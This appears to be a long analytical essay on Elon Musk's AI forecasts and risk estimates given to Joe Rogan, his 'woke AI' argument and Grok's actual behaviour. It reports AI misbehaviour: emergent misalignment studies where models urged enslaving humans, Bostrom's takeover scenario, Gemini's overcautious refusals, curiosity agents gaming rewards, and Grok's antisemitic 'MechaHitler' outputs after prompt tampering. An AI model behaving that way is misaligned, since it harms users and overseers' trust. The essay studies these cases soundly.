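Katja Grace and colleagues ran a much larger version of their 2016 survey in late 2023, with 2,778 AI researchers. The median estimate for the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, was again 5 per cent, and the mean was 9 per cent. Medians for other versions of the question ranged from 5 to 10 per cent. Depending on the wording, 38 to 51 per cent of researchers put the chance of outcomes as bad as extinction at 10 per cent or more. Musk is therefore more worried than the typical researcher, but many researchers give estimates like his.

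Superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events, are far less worried. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for specialists in AI risk. Musk's 20 per cent is more than 50 times the superforecasters' figure. But the same superforecasters gave only a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI reached that standard in July 2025. Since they badly underestimated AI's abilities, they may have underestimated its dangers too.

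These comparisons are valid only if everyone means the same thing by a bad outcome. Some of Grace's questions were about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. According to Novak, Musk told *The Economist* that humans would no longer be in charge of the world in ten years. He also compared people to chimpanzees facing a much cleverer species. If losing charge of the world counts as severe disempowerment, his answer to those questions would be well above 50 per cent. His 80 per cent for a good outcome appears to include futures in which AI runs the world and treats people well.

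### The word "only"

Musk may have meant "only" as a dark joke, since he had just given the more cheerful number and often uses deadpan humour. If he meant it seriously, he was presenting a one in five chance of everyone's death as good news.

Musk's rockets have to meet a much stricter standard. The FAA will not license a launch if it expects more than 0.0001 deaths or serious injuries among the public, or one casualty in 10,000 launches. A 20 per cent chance of killing eight billion people is an expected 1.6 billion deaths, which is 16 trillion times the limit. SpaceX asked the agency to waive this rule in 2020, and the agency refused.

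Musk could answer that a rocket launch offers the public very little in return for the risk, while AI may offer cures for most diseases and enormous wealth. The Stanford economist Charles Jones analysed this trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In his main example, AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction each year. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to people's well-being, they would choose to run the AI for about 40 years, accepting a one in three chance of extinction to become some 55 times richer. If each doubling adds less than the one before, as many economists assume, they would accept a total risk of a few per cent at most. They would accept far more if AI also greatly lengthened their lives. Accepting a 20 per cent risk is therefore defensible under some assumptions, but it requires an argument, and calling the risk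 "only" 20 per cent doesn't provide one.

It also matters whether people have agreed to take the risk. Minton Beddoes asked Musk whether he would board a rocket that had a 10 to 20 per cent chance of exploding and killing him. According to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, he said he would, and added that all anyone could do was reduce the probability of a bad outcome. A passenger on such a rocket chooses the risk, as does a patient who accepts a dangerous operation, but nobody has asked the other eight billion people whether they accept the risk from AI.

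Musk's mood about AI has varied more than his estimate of the odds of annihilation. In July 2025 he said that even if AI proved bad for humanity, he would want to be there to see it (Hetzner, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, 2025). That December he told the podcaster Katie Miller, in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, that he had nightmares about AI and would slow it down if he could. By July 2026 he was advising people to "enjoy the ride".

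Rogan took the 20 per cent figure more seriously than Musk seemed to. A few weeks after the February episode, Rogan repeated it to the comedian Andrew Schulz in episode 2285. He said, "That's not a good number," and compared it to Russian roulette with two bullets in ten chambers, according to Sportskeeda. That comparison is accurate, and the risk is slightly higher than in the usual game, where one bullet in a six-chamber revolver gives a 17 per cent chance of death.

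### The dates

Musk's dates are easier to judge than his odds, because some of them have passed. He was making such forecasts well before he gave Rogan any. In July 2020 he told *The New York Times* that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In March 2024 he replied on X to a clip from Rogan's interview with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, predicting that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 and all humans combined by 2029. He has kept updating both dates since, on X, at the World Economic Forum in Davos and in interviews. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying in January 2026 that he was "confident" AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030.

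In the October 2025 episode, Musk told Rogan that in five or six years most of what people watch and listen to would be AI-generated, and that phones would no longer have apps or operating systems.

| Said | Where | Forecast | Due | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | *The New York Times* | AI vastly smarter than humans | July 2025 | Missed |
| March 2024 | X | Smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed |
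| March 2024 | X | Smarter than all humans combined | 2029 | Open |
| December 2024 | X | Smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| December 2024 | X | Smarter than all humans combined, "maybe" | 2027 or 2028 | Open |
| February 2025 | **Rogan, 2281** | Smarter than the smartest human | End of 2026 to early 2027 | Nearly due; true in some fields |
| February 2025 | **Rogan, 2281** | Smarter than all humans combined | 2029 or 2030 | Open |
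| February 2025 | **Rogan, 2281** | AI-powered sex robots on sale | Early 2030 | Open |
| October 2025 | **Rogan, 2404** | Most media AI-generated; phones without apps | 2030 or 2031 | Open |
| January 2026 | Davos | Smarter than any human | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | Nearly due; true in some fields |
| January 2026 | Davos | Smarter than all humans combined | 2030 or 2031 | Open |
| July 2026 | *The Economist* | AI exceeds human intelligence | 2031 | Open |
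| July 2026 | *The Economist* | Humans no longer in charge; money no longer matters | 2036 | Open |

Between March 2024 and January 2026, Musk's date for AI smarter than any one person slipped steadily, by one to two years in total, or about as much time as had passed. His date for AI smarter than everyone together has slipped too. In December 2024 he put the probability of reaching that level by 2030 at about 100 per cent, but thirteen months later in Davos he said 2030 or 2031.

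In his July 2026 forecast, Musk probably meant AI smarter than all humans combined, because in Davos he had also described that milestone as five years away. If he meant AI smarter than any single person, the forecast would look like a big retreat, since he had expected that by 2027.

### Whether AI has passed the smartest human

As of late 2026, the case for Musk's forecast depends heavily on the task, and it is strong in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a count published in December 2026 by the LessWrong writer djbinder, found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems had been resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than mathematicians had resolved between 1992 and 2025, and no single mathematician has a comparable record.

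AI models do less well at ordinary professional work. The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. The models tended to rely on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. A system that proves famous theorems but falls short of a competent analyst is not smarter than the smartest human in the general sense that Musk's words imply. His forecast to Rogan has a few months left, and people will probably end up arguing about how to define its terms.

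### Smarter than all humans combined

This milestone is even harder to test, since nobody has a measure of humanity's combined intelligence. Musk seems to mean computing power. The profile accompanying *Elon Musk Explains How Neuralink Will Save Humans From The AI Apocalypse!* reports that he expects AGI around 2029 or 2030, when the world's computers may exceed the total computing power of the higher functions of human brains.

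A rough calculation can test that idea. Joseph Carlsmith, in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, estimated that matching one brain might take about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, with a plausible range from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>. An H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, performs about 10<sup>15</sup>, so matching eight billion brains would take about eight billion chips. Epoch AI estimated that the world had the equivalent of about 15 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that the total was roughly tripling each year. At that rate, it would reach eight billion in late 2031.

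That is close to Musk's date, but the agreement is partly luck. Using either end of Carlsmith's range moves the answer by about four years, so the crossing point could come anywhere from 2027 to 2035, and growth may slow before then. More importantly, the calculation estimates only when enough hardware might exist. Intelligence also requires knowing how to use that hardware, which the calculation doesn't address.

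Other forecasters disagree widely about related milestones. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a more cautious panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical job. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The panel answered before most of the year's results in mathematics.

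Musk complained to *The Economist* that people don't realise his predictions will come true. Its article *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* compares his view of himself to Cassandra, the prophetess of Greek myth whom nobody believed, and argues that he is worth listening to. On AI, that is partly right. His 2020 forecast was wrong, but the typical researcher in Toby Walsh's early 2017 survey gave human-level machines only an even chance of arriving by the 2060s. That now looks like a much bigger mistake. A listener could reasonably have taken Musk's forecasts as a sign that AI would advance faster than most experts thought, while adding several years to any date he gave.

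## 2025: "woke" AI as the danger and truth-seeking AI as the remedy

In February 2025, Musk told Rogan there was a 20 per cent chance of annihilation. His examples of AI going wrong involved "woke" AI, his term for AI trained to put progressive social values above truth or human life. In October, he told Rogan that the most important thing for safety was to build AI that seeks the truth instead.

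### The argument in the two episodes

Musk described two disasters in February. In the first, an all-powerful "woke nanny AI" rules over people and, as Sportskeeda's *Executes you if you misgender someone* quotes him, "just executes you if you misgender someone". (Misgendering someone means referring to them as a gender they don't identify with, such as calling a transgender woman "he".) People could survive this AI by watching their language. In the second, developers teach an AI that misgendering is the worst possible thing, and it kills all humans to make sure nobody ever does it.

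Musk offered Grok as the alternative, calling it "at least aspirationally a maximally truth-seeking AI", even when the truth was politically incorrect. Musk Wiki has this line and the annihilation example. Deccan Herald also reports that he wanted a system that "doesn't tell you that misgendering is worse than nuclear war".

Musk made this argument more fully in the October episode. Speak's *#2404*, an automatic transcript, is badly garbled (it turns ChatGPT into "Chargebee T"), but the argument is easy to follow. Musk first said that nobody would ultimately control digital superintelligence, any more than chimpanzees control humans, but he still thought the values people put into it mattered. He thought it should above all be "maximally truth-seeking", and that developers should not "force the AI to believe things that are false". SPORTbible quotes these phrases in almost the same form.

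Musk reasoned that making an AI believe a lie can "drive AI crazy", with worse results as it grows more powerful. He said Google's Gemini had been instructed to make everything diverse, so it drew the American Founding Fathers as a group of diverse women even though it knew this was untrue. He also claimed that chatbots had ranked misgendering as worse than nuclear war, which Rogan called terrible and dystopian but "also hilarious". Musk then repeated the annihilation example from February and added that a powerful AI that believed everyone must be diverse might decide there could be no straight white men, and so execute him and Rogan.

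Rogan asked how such ideas got into an AI. Musk blamed the internet text it learns from and the human tutors who mark its answers as good or bad. If the tutors reward diverse pictures and punish the rest, he said, every picture will be diverse. He thought overcoming this took immense effort, which he said xAI had made. He also claimed that Grok was the only chatbot that weighed all human lives equally. He was not gloomy, though, and in the same episode he forecast a "universal high income."

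### What Gemini said about Caitlyn Jenner

In both 2025 episodes, Musk relied on the claim that a chatbot had called misgendering worse than nuclear war. In October he said ChatGPT and Gemini had both once ranked misgendering Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender woman and former Olympic champion, as worse than a nuclear war that kills everyone.

The story dates to February 2024, when a user asked Gemini whether it would be acceptable to misgender Jenner to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The Week's *Elon Musk slams Google over Gemini AI's answer on misgendering Caitlyn Jenner* (2024) reports that Gemini answered no. Pinkvilla's *Elon Musk Attacks Google Over Gemini AI's Response On Misgendering Caitlyn Jenner* reports that Gemini then called the question complex, said there was no easy answer, and began to list considerations on each side.

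That answer is foolish, but Musk described a different one. The user had asked whether an act was permissible, and Musk changed the question to which of two things was worse. People who hold absolute moral rules routinely separate these questions. Immanuel Kant argued that it is wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding, but he did not think that lying was worse than murder.

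Musk probably also merged two stories when he included ChatGPT. Daily Dot (2024) reports that in 2023 ChatGPT refused to approve of saying a racial slur to prevent a nuclear war, a similar dilemma with a different offence.

The same article reports that when the security expert Robert Graham put the Jenner question to Grok, Musk's own chatbot, it also answered no, and added that "It's never acceptable to intentionally misgender someone." Other users got more nuanced replies from Grok that reached the same conclusion. A few screenshots are weak evidence of how often a chatbot gives an answer, since the same question can produce different replies, but the Gemini story relies on screenshots too. If two rival companies' chatbots gave the same answer, Google's internal culture is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

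Musk posted on 25 February that Gemini's answer was "extremely alarming" because Google would make the model central to all its products. He said a senior Google executive had told him the problem would take a few months to fix, but he doubted that Google could fix it without firing the people responsible. He also wrote that AI "mirrors the mistakes of its creators" and that maximal truth-seeking was, in his opinion, the only approach to AI safety that would work. These were the main points of the argument he made twenty months later, in October 2025. In the November 2024 episode, he told Rogan the Jenner story mainly as a joke at Google's expense (*Elon Musk Explains How Neuralink Will Save Humans From The AI Apocalypse!*, transcript).

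### What Google changed

The pictures caused more trouble for Google than the Jenner answer. Albergotti (2024) reported in *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'* that Gemini had sometimes declined to depict white people, and had inserted women or people of colour when users asked for Vikings, Nazis or the Pope. Musk's complaint about historical accuracy was therefore justified.

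Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), the senior vice president responsible, admitted that some of the pictures were "inaccurate or even offensive". GZERO Media quotes the company's two explanations. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people without allowing for cases where a range was plainly wrong, and the model had become far more cautious than intended, treating harmless requests as sensitive. Google was talking about images, but excessive caution would also explain why a chatbot refuses to make any exception to a rule about misgendering.

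Four days later Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in a memo that some responses had "shown bias". Gizmodo notes that he was referring to text as well as images. He promised structural changes, new product guidelines, a better launch process and more testing, according to Michigan Public (2024). Google let some paying users generate images of people again that August, with a new model.

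Google was less open about Gemini's text answers. Senator Lummis's office complained in a letter that the company had made no public statement acknowledging the "concerning text outputs". Some answers changed anyway. Futurism's *Gemini Gaffes* found that Gemini soon said yes when asked if someone could use a racial slur to save the world from a nuclear apocalypse.

Musk told Rogan that Gemini was still biased but had learned not to show it. He also said that he had phoned Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, who blamed another team at Google for reprogramming the model to show only diverse women and "to prefer nuclear war over misgendering". No one else has confirmed the call. It is hard to believe that any team deliberately taught the model to prefer nuclear war, and Google's published explanation accounts for its behavior without any such intent.

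### The reasoning step by step

Musk's annihilation example has the following structure:

1. Some future AI will be so powerful that nobody can stop it.
2. Its developers may have trained it to treat one social value, such as avoiding misgendering, as more important than anything else.
3. If so, it will pursue that value literally, by whatever method is most certain to work.
4. The most certain way to prevent misgendering is to have no people.
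5. The AI may therefore kill everyone.

This is a standard alignment worry with a political example. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell imagines asking a superintelligent machine to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and suggests that it might give everyone tumours to run more medical trials. Musk's 2017 story to the governors, about an AI that starts a war to raise the value of its shares, works the same way. In each case the danger comes from the third step. The value in the second step could be almost anything, since an AI that treated sadness or the common cold as the worst thing in the world could also end it by eliminating people.

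The argument is therefore better than it sounds, but it doesn't depend on the AI being "woke". A conservative AI that put preventing blasphemy above everything else would be just as dangerous. Musk's nanny AI poses a different danger, because its values would be the problem even if it understood them perfectly. It resembles a religious police force with unlimited power, and an AI with any politics could pose this danger too.

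The second premise is the weakest. Developers train chatbots to follow many rules, and no company is known to have told a model that avoiding misgendering or promoting diversity matters more than anything else. Gemini's answer doesn't show that one did. At most, Gemini was following a rule about its own conduct, roughly "never approve of misgendering". An AI with that rule would refuse to approve of misgendering even to stop a war, which could be catastrophic. But it would have no reason to kill anyone, because other people's misgendering wouldn't break its rule. Musk's scenario requires an AI with a goal for the whole world, such as "minimize misgendering".

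### What is sound in the complaint

Musk was right that many chatbots lean to the left. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Shibani Santurkar, Esin Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared language models' answers to American opinion surveys with those of 60 demographic groups. After training with human feedback, models moved closer to the views of liberal, educated and well-off Americans. One OpenAI model's answers expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99 per cent of the time, a higher rate than in any large group of voters.

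In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, David Rozado (2024) gave 24 chatbots 11 political orientation tests, most of which placed most of the chatbots left of centre. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) showed about 10,000 Americans the answers that 24 models gave to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought that nearly all the models leaned left.

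These studies support Musk's account of the tutors more than his claim to Rogan that a model simply trained on internet text will repeat "woke" beliefs. Rozado also tested five models that had been trained on such text but not yet for conversation, and they scored near the centre. He treated that result as inconclusive because their answers were often incoherent, but it fits Santurkar and colleagues' finding that the shift came with human feedback.

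The size of the bias is harder to establish. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Paul Röttger and colleagues found that models often gave one opinion when forced to choose from a list and another when free to answer in their own words. Small changes in wording also altered the results. In October 2025, three weeks before the episode, OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's replies showed any political bias. OpenAI was assessing its own product. Because most conversations have nothing to do with politics, there could still be a noticeable slant in those that do.

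Musk's suspicion that retraining can hide an attitude without removing it also has support, though the evidence concerns racial prejudice rather than "woke" bias. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, gave models sentences in African American English and in standard American English. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical trials, convicted them and sentenced them to death more often. Asked directly about Black people, the same models were much more positive. Training with human feedback improved what they said openly but left the hidden prejudice in place.

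Some evidence supports the claim that bad training can drive an AI crazy. In the same week as the February episode, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) published *Emergent Misalignment*. They trained one of OpenAI's models on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't tell the user. The model then gave alarming answers to about a fifth of a set of questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) got a similar effect by training models on bad medical advice, which is closer to Musk's idea of teaching an AI falsehoods.

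However, the damage may come from training examples that show an assistant harming people who trust it, rather than from falsehood itself. When Betley and colleagues changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class, the model learned to write the same code, but its other answers stayed normal. If this explanation is right, a picture of a Black Viking is much less dangerous to train on than bad medical advice, although both are inaccurate.

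### Whether a truth-seeking AI would value people

A truth-seeking AI would depict the Founding Fathers correctly, because there is a fact about what they looked like. Truth-seeking would not fix the Jenner answer in the same way, because no amount of historical or scientific evidence can establish that a nuclear war is worse than an insult. That is a moral judgement, and nearly everyone makes it because they already care whether people live or die.

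The philosopher David Hume pointed out this gap in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), where he noticed that writers on morality shifted abruptly from describing what is the case to saying what ought to be, without explaining how they got from one to the other. A conclusion about what ought to happen needs at least one premise about what matters. A skilled torturer understands pain very well, and an AI could likewise know exactly how radiation kills people, how much it hurts and how their families grieve, and still have no reason to prevent it.

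Bostrom applies the same thought to machines. His orthogonality thesis holds that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. If the thesis is right, an AI would not become kind merely by learning more. But the thesis is only about what is possible, and a real AI might pick up decent values as it becomes intelligent. Today's chatbots mostly give sensible answers about the worth of human life. They learned this from human writing and human feedback, the two sources that Musk blames for making them "woke".

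Some philosophers reject the gap, or think it matters less than Hume's followers suppose. If there are moral truths, an AI devoted to truth might discover them. But it might not act on them, just as people often do things they know are wrong. Musk might also dislike what it discovered. Larry Page, by Musk's account, thought it was wrong to favour humans over digital minds. The "extinctionist" Les Knight thinks the Earth would be better off without people. Musk promised an AI that would tell politically incorrect truths, but he clearly would not accept either of these views as true. He puts his commitment to humanity before his commitment to truth-seeking, and an AI would need to be committed to humanity too.

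Truth is also a goal that a powerful system could pursue literally. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines an AI whose only task is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a then-unproved conjecture about prime numbers. It converts the solar system into computing hardware, including the bodies of the mathematicians who wanted the answer. By Musk's own reasoning about misgendering, an AI taught that false belief was the worst thing in the world could kill everyone to prevent it.

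Musk did not supply the missing step when he made the argument to Rogan in October, but he had done so when he introduced xAI in July 2023. He argued then that a curious AI would find people too interesting to destroy, and that all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system were probably less interesting than humanity. A month after the October episode, he made a similar argument to the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath, treating truth, curiosity and a sense of beauty as separate requirements.

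This is his best reply, and it has some merit. A civilisation contains far more to learn than a barren rock, and nobody can recover it once it is gone. An AI whose goal was to understand the universe would have a reason not to destroy something it had not finished studying.

But that protects people the way a rare manuscript is protected. The AI might keep a few thousand people, or a detailed recording of them, and use the rest of the planet for something else. It might find wars and epidemics more instructive than peace. Even if it preferred people as they are, it could lose interest once it understood them well enough to predict them.

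Programs designed to be curious have also proved easy to distract. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Yuri Burda and colleagues (2018) placed a program in a virtual maze and rewarded it for reaching situations it could not predict. This worked until they added a television and let the program change the channels at random. The screen always showed something unexpected, so the program was drawn to it and became much slower to reach the goal. Better definitions of curiosity can reduce this problem, but someone has to choose the definition, and what is interesting is not necessarily good for people.

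A stronger safety argument for truth concerns telling it, not just seeking it. An AI that always reported its plans honestly would be much easier to supervise, because people could ask it what it was about to do and stop it. Owain Evans and colleagues set out standards for such systems in *Truthful AI* (2021). But accurate beliefs don't guarantee honest speech, and an AI that understood people better could also deceive them better. Even perfect honesty would protect people only while they had the power to act on what they heard, and Musk told Rogan that they would eventually lose that power.

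### Who decides what is true

A company that wants to reward an AI for true answers first has to decide which answers are true. This is easy for the date of a battle, much harder for the effect of a minimum wage on jobs, where competent economists disagree, and harder still for whether a statement about Jenner misgenders her. People who agree on every biological fact can still disagree about that, because the dispute is partly about what "woman" means.

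Musk told Rogan that the internet is full of false and "woke" material, and that Grok's answers are true only because xAI has pushed it in that direction. If so, the standard for what is true must come from xAI's staff, their instructions and the sources they trust rather than from the internet, just as Google's came from its own staff, instructions and sources.

He also gave Rogan a good reason to distrust any such group. He said people in San Francisco don't notice their politics, just as a fish doesn't think about water, so they mistake the views around them for the centre. This is a fair comparison that applies to everyone, including Musk. He later told Rogan that they were both centrists, a few minutes after describing a "woke mind virus" and nearly a year after campaigning for Trump. Someone who can't see his own bias is poorly placed to judge whether an AI is biased. Companies can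 reduce the problem by publishing the instructions they give their models, using raters who disagree with each other, and having the model explain a dispute when the evidence doesn't settle it. Westwood and colleagues found that people saw less slant in the answers when the researchers prompted the models to be neutral.

Training for truth may not produce the politics Musk expects. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Suyash Fulay and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on standard collections of true and false statements, then had them score political opinions. Reward models are the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. They tended to score left-leaning statements higher, most strongly on subjects like climate, energy and trade unions. On taxes and the death penalty, the effect was weak or reversed. The collections may be slanted,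 or the facts may support the left on some subjects and the right on others. In either case, a developer who wanted both truth and political balance would sometimes have to choose between them.

The American government took up Musk's language in July 2025, between the two episodes, when Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order tells agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. It also names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that can distort AI, so it takes a side on a contested political question while requiring neutrality. Its examples of failures include the pictures of the Founding Fathers and the answer about misgendering and a nuclear apocalypse, which it reports more accurately than Musk did. It treats both as the same kind of failure, although only the first was a factual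 error.

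## How Grok has behaved compared with what Musk told Rogan

Musk presented Grok to Rogan as a truth-seeking AI that people could already use, so its record is some evidence of whether his remedy works.

In the February 2025 episode, Musk gave a live demonstration of Grok's voice modes, one of which is called "unhinged". Musk Wiki notes that the transcript gives the chatbot its own speaker label. In October, according to Speak, Musk recommended pointing a phone at a party guest, asking Grok for a "vulgar roast" and repeatedly asking for something more vulgar. He then brought up the unhinged mode, and Rogan recalled that Musk had shown it to him. All this fitted Musk's promise that Grok would say what other chatbots would not, but Grok's willingness to be rude doesn't show that it is truthful.

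Musk's claims about Grok's truthfulness grew bolder between the two episodes. In February he called Grok "aspirationally" truth-seeking. In October he said xAI had "only really recently" made breakthroughs in getting Grok to say what is true and to be consistent. Grok's most notorious false and offensive posts of 2025 came before the October episode, so its later behaviour is a fairer test of that claim. He also told Rogan that Grok was the only AI that weighed human lives equally, and that Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia xAI had launched four days earlier, would correct Wikipedia.

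### Whether Grok values all lives equally

Musk said a researcher had tested several AIs and found that ChatGPT valued a white man from Germany a twentieth as much as a black man from Nigeria. He didn't name the researcher, but he almost certainly meant Arctotherium (2025), a pseudonymous writer who had published such a test on 24 October, a week before the episode.

Arctotherium borrowed the method from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), co-written by Dan Hendrycks, the adviser xAI named when it launched. The researchers describe two outcomes to a model, such as different numbers of people from two countries being saved from a terminal illness, and the model must reply "A" or "B". They ask each question in both orders, since a model may favour whichever option comes first, and repeat this for many pairs.

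The next step turns the choices into numbers. The researchers assume that the utility of each outcome, meaning how much the model values it, varies around an average μ with a variance σ². The chance that the model prefers outcome *x* to outcome *y* is then

Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A computer finds the averages and variances that best reproduce the model's choices. For each group of people, the researchers then fit a curve, *U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*, which gives the utility of saving *N* lives.

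An exchange rate is the pair of numbers at which two groups' curves give equal utility. One Japanese life has a utility of *b*<sub>Japan</sub>, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. The number of American lives that matches it is

*N* = e<sup>(*b*<sub>Japan</sub> − *b*<sub>US</sub>) / *a*<sub>US</sub></sup>.

For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, Mazeika and colleagues found that *N* was roughly 10. These ratios look dramatic because they grow exponentially with the difference between the two *b* values. A difference of 2.3 times *a*<sub>US</sub> gives a ratio of 10, and a difference of 3 times *a*<sub>US</sub> gives a ratio of 20.

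Arctotherium ran the test on newer models. GPT-5 valued white lives about a twentieth as much as non-white lives, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued them an eighth as much as Black lives. Grok 4 Fast valued the races nearly equally. With a Hispanic life set at 1, Statement's *Are AI models racist?* puts Grok's values at 0.94 for white lives, 0.98 for Black lives, and 1.01 for Middle Eastern and East Asian lives. Musk therefore reported Grok's result fairly. His comparison of a German and a Nigerian seems to combine two separate findings, that GPT-4o valued Nigerians about 20 times as highly as Americans and that GPT-5 valued other races about 20 times as highly as white people.

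One of the method's serious weaknesses is that it forces the model to choose. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison of countries with GPT-4o and added a neutral option. GPT-4o chose "no preference" for every pair. Without that option, a ranking of nationalities reappeared.

The results also depend on the wording. The original question asks the model which state of the world it would prefer, without telling it that its answer decides who lives. GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities and religions become much weaker when it is told this, and letting a model reason before it answers brings the rates much closer to 1. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" at the top of a list of immigrant groups and "illegal aliens" near the bottom, although the two terms describe much the same people. The test may therefore measure the connotations of words as much as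 any settled view about whose life matters.

These objections weaken the case against Grok's rivals more than they weaken the result for Grok, which gave nearly equal answers even in a format that tends to produce unequal ones. But Arctotherium tested only one version of Grok, which the programmer Simon Willison describes as 15 times cheaper than the full Grok 4. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* now applies a similar method to Grok 4.3 and lets the model give a brief reason before answering, but it ranks famous people, companies and countries rather than comparing the value of ordinary lives.

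In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) ran a different kind of test on 14 models, including a later Grok model, Grok 4.1 Fast. They gave each model 100 everyday dilemmas and recorded its decisions when it knew nothing about the person involved. They then revealed the person's gender and race, and counted how often this moved the decision towards the person's interests and how often it moved it away. The net bias is the first rate minus the second, in percentage points, so a positive figure means that revealing the person's group helped them more often than it hurt them. In another version, the model had to work out the person's gender and race from a logic puzzle.

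| Group | Grok, identity stated | Grok, identity inferred | Average of 13 models, stated | Average of 13 models, inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | +13.5 | −3.7 | +0.5 | −2.7 |
| Women | +7.5 | +6.0 | +2.8 | −0.9 |
| Non-binary people | +3.1 | +3.4 | +3.1 | −0.5 |
| Asian | +10.6 | +5.5 | +3.9 | +0.3 |
| Black | +4.4 | −0.5 | +1.9 | −1.4 |
| Hispanic | +5.9 | +7.2 | −0.1 | −5.1 |
| Muslim | +11.3 | +2.8 | +2.2 | −0.9 |
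| White | +4.2 | −7.6 | +2.8 | −0.1 |

(The averages leave out a model that refused to answer most of the questions.)

When the question stated people's identities, Grok treated the five racial and religious groups more evenly than any other model, with 7.1 points between the best- and worst-treated. When Grok had to infer the identities, the gap grew to 14.8 points, which is about typical, and white people were treated worst. Grok solved nearly all the puzzles, so it rarely got the identities wrong. The samples are small enough that chance could explain both gaps, but chance is less likely to explain the 17-point fall for men.

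The results of *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which had models decide on university applications, are harder to reconcile with what Musk told Rogan. In 67.5 per cent of its answers, Grok's written reasoning mentioned the applicant's race, which it had guessed from details such as the name, and counted minority status in the applicant's favour. It wrote that one applicant "adds diversity value". OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had the same bias but mentioned race in only 6 per cent of its answers. Grok at least stated its reasons, which makes the bias easier to find and correct. On loan applications, it noted people's backgrounds but dismissed them as irrelevant.

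Even a perfect score for equality would not support Musk's theory of safety, because the equal value of lives is a moral principle, not a factual finding. Arctotherium guessed that xAI had deliberately trained Grok to be egalitarian, and urged the company to explain how. If the guess is right, Grok is a good example of developers choosing a decent value and instilling it directly. Google was trying to do the same, much more clumsily, when it tuned Gemini to draw a range of people.

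### Whether Grok tells the truth

A few days before the February episode, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a company gives a model before the user's message. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI, and the company removed the instruction.

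On 14 May 2025 Grok began answering unrelated posts on X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, the claim that white farmers there are victims of an organised campaign of extermination. Crime figures don't support the claim, but Musk, who grew up in the country, has often promoted it. xAI said someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation at about 3.15 that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and have staff monitor the chatbot around the clock.

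Eight weeks later, on 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, made antisemitic remarks about people's surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk said it had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI apologised and blamed a code change, live for 16 hours, that had restored old instructions. The instructions told Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering and not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. xAI said this had led Grok to echo extremist users. The company removed the code and published a new prompt.

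That explanation is plausible, and it shows a problem with Musk's remedy. xAI wanted Grok to state unpopular truths, but telling it to offend the politically correct encourages unpopular statements whether or not they are true.

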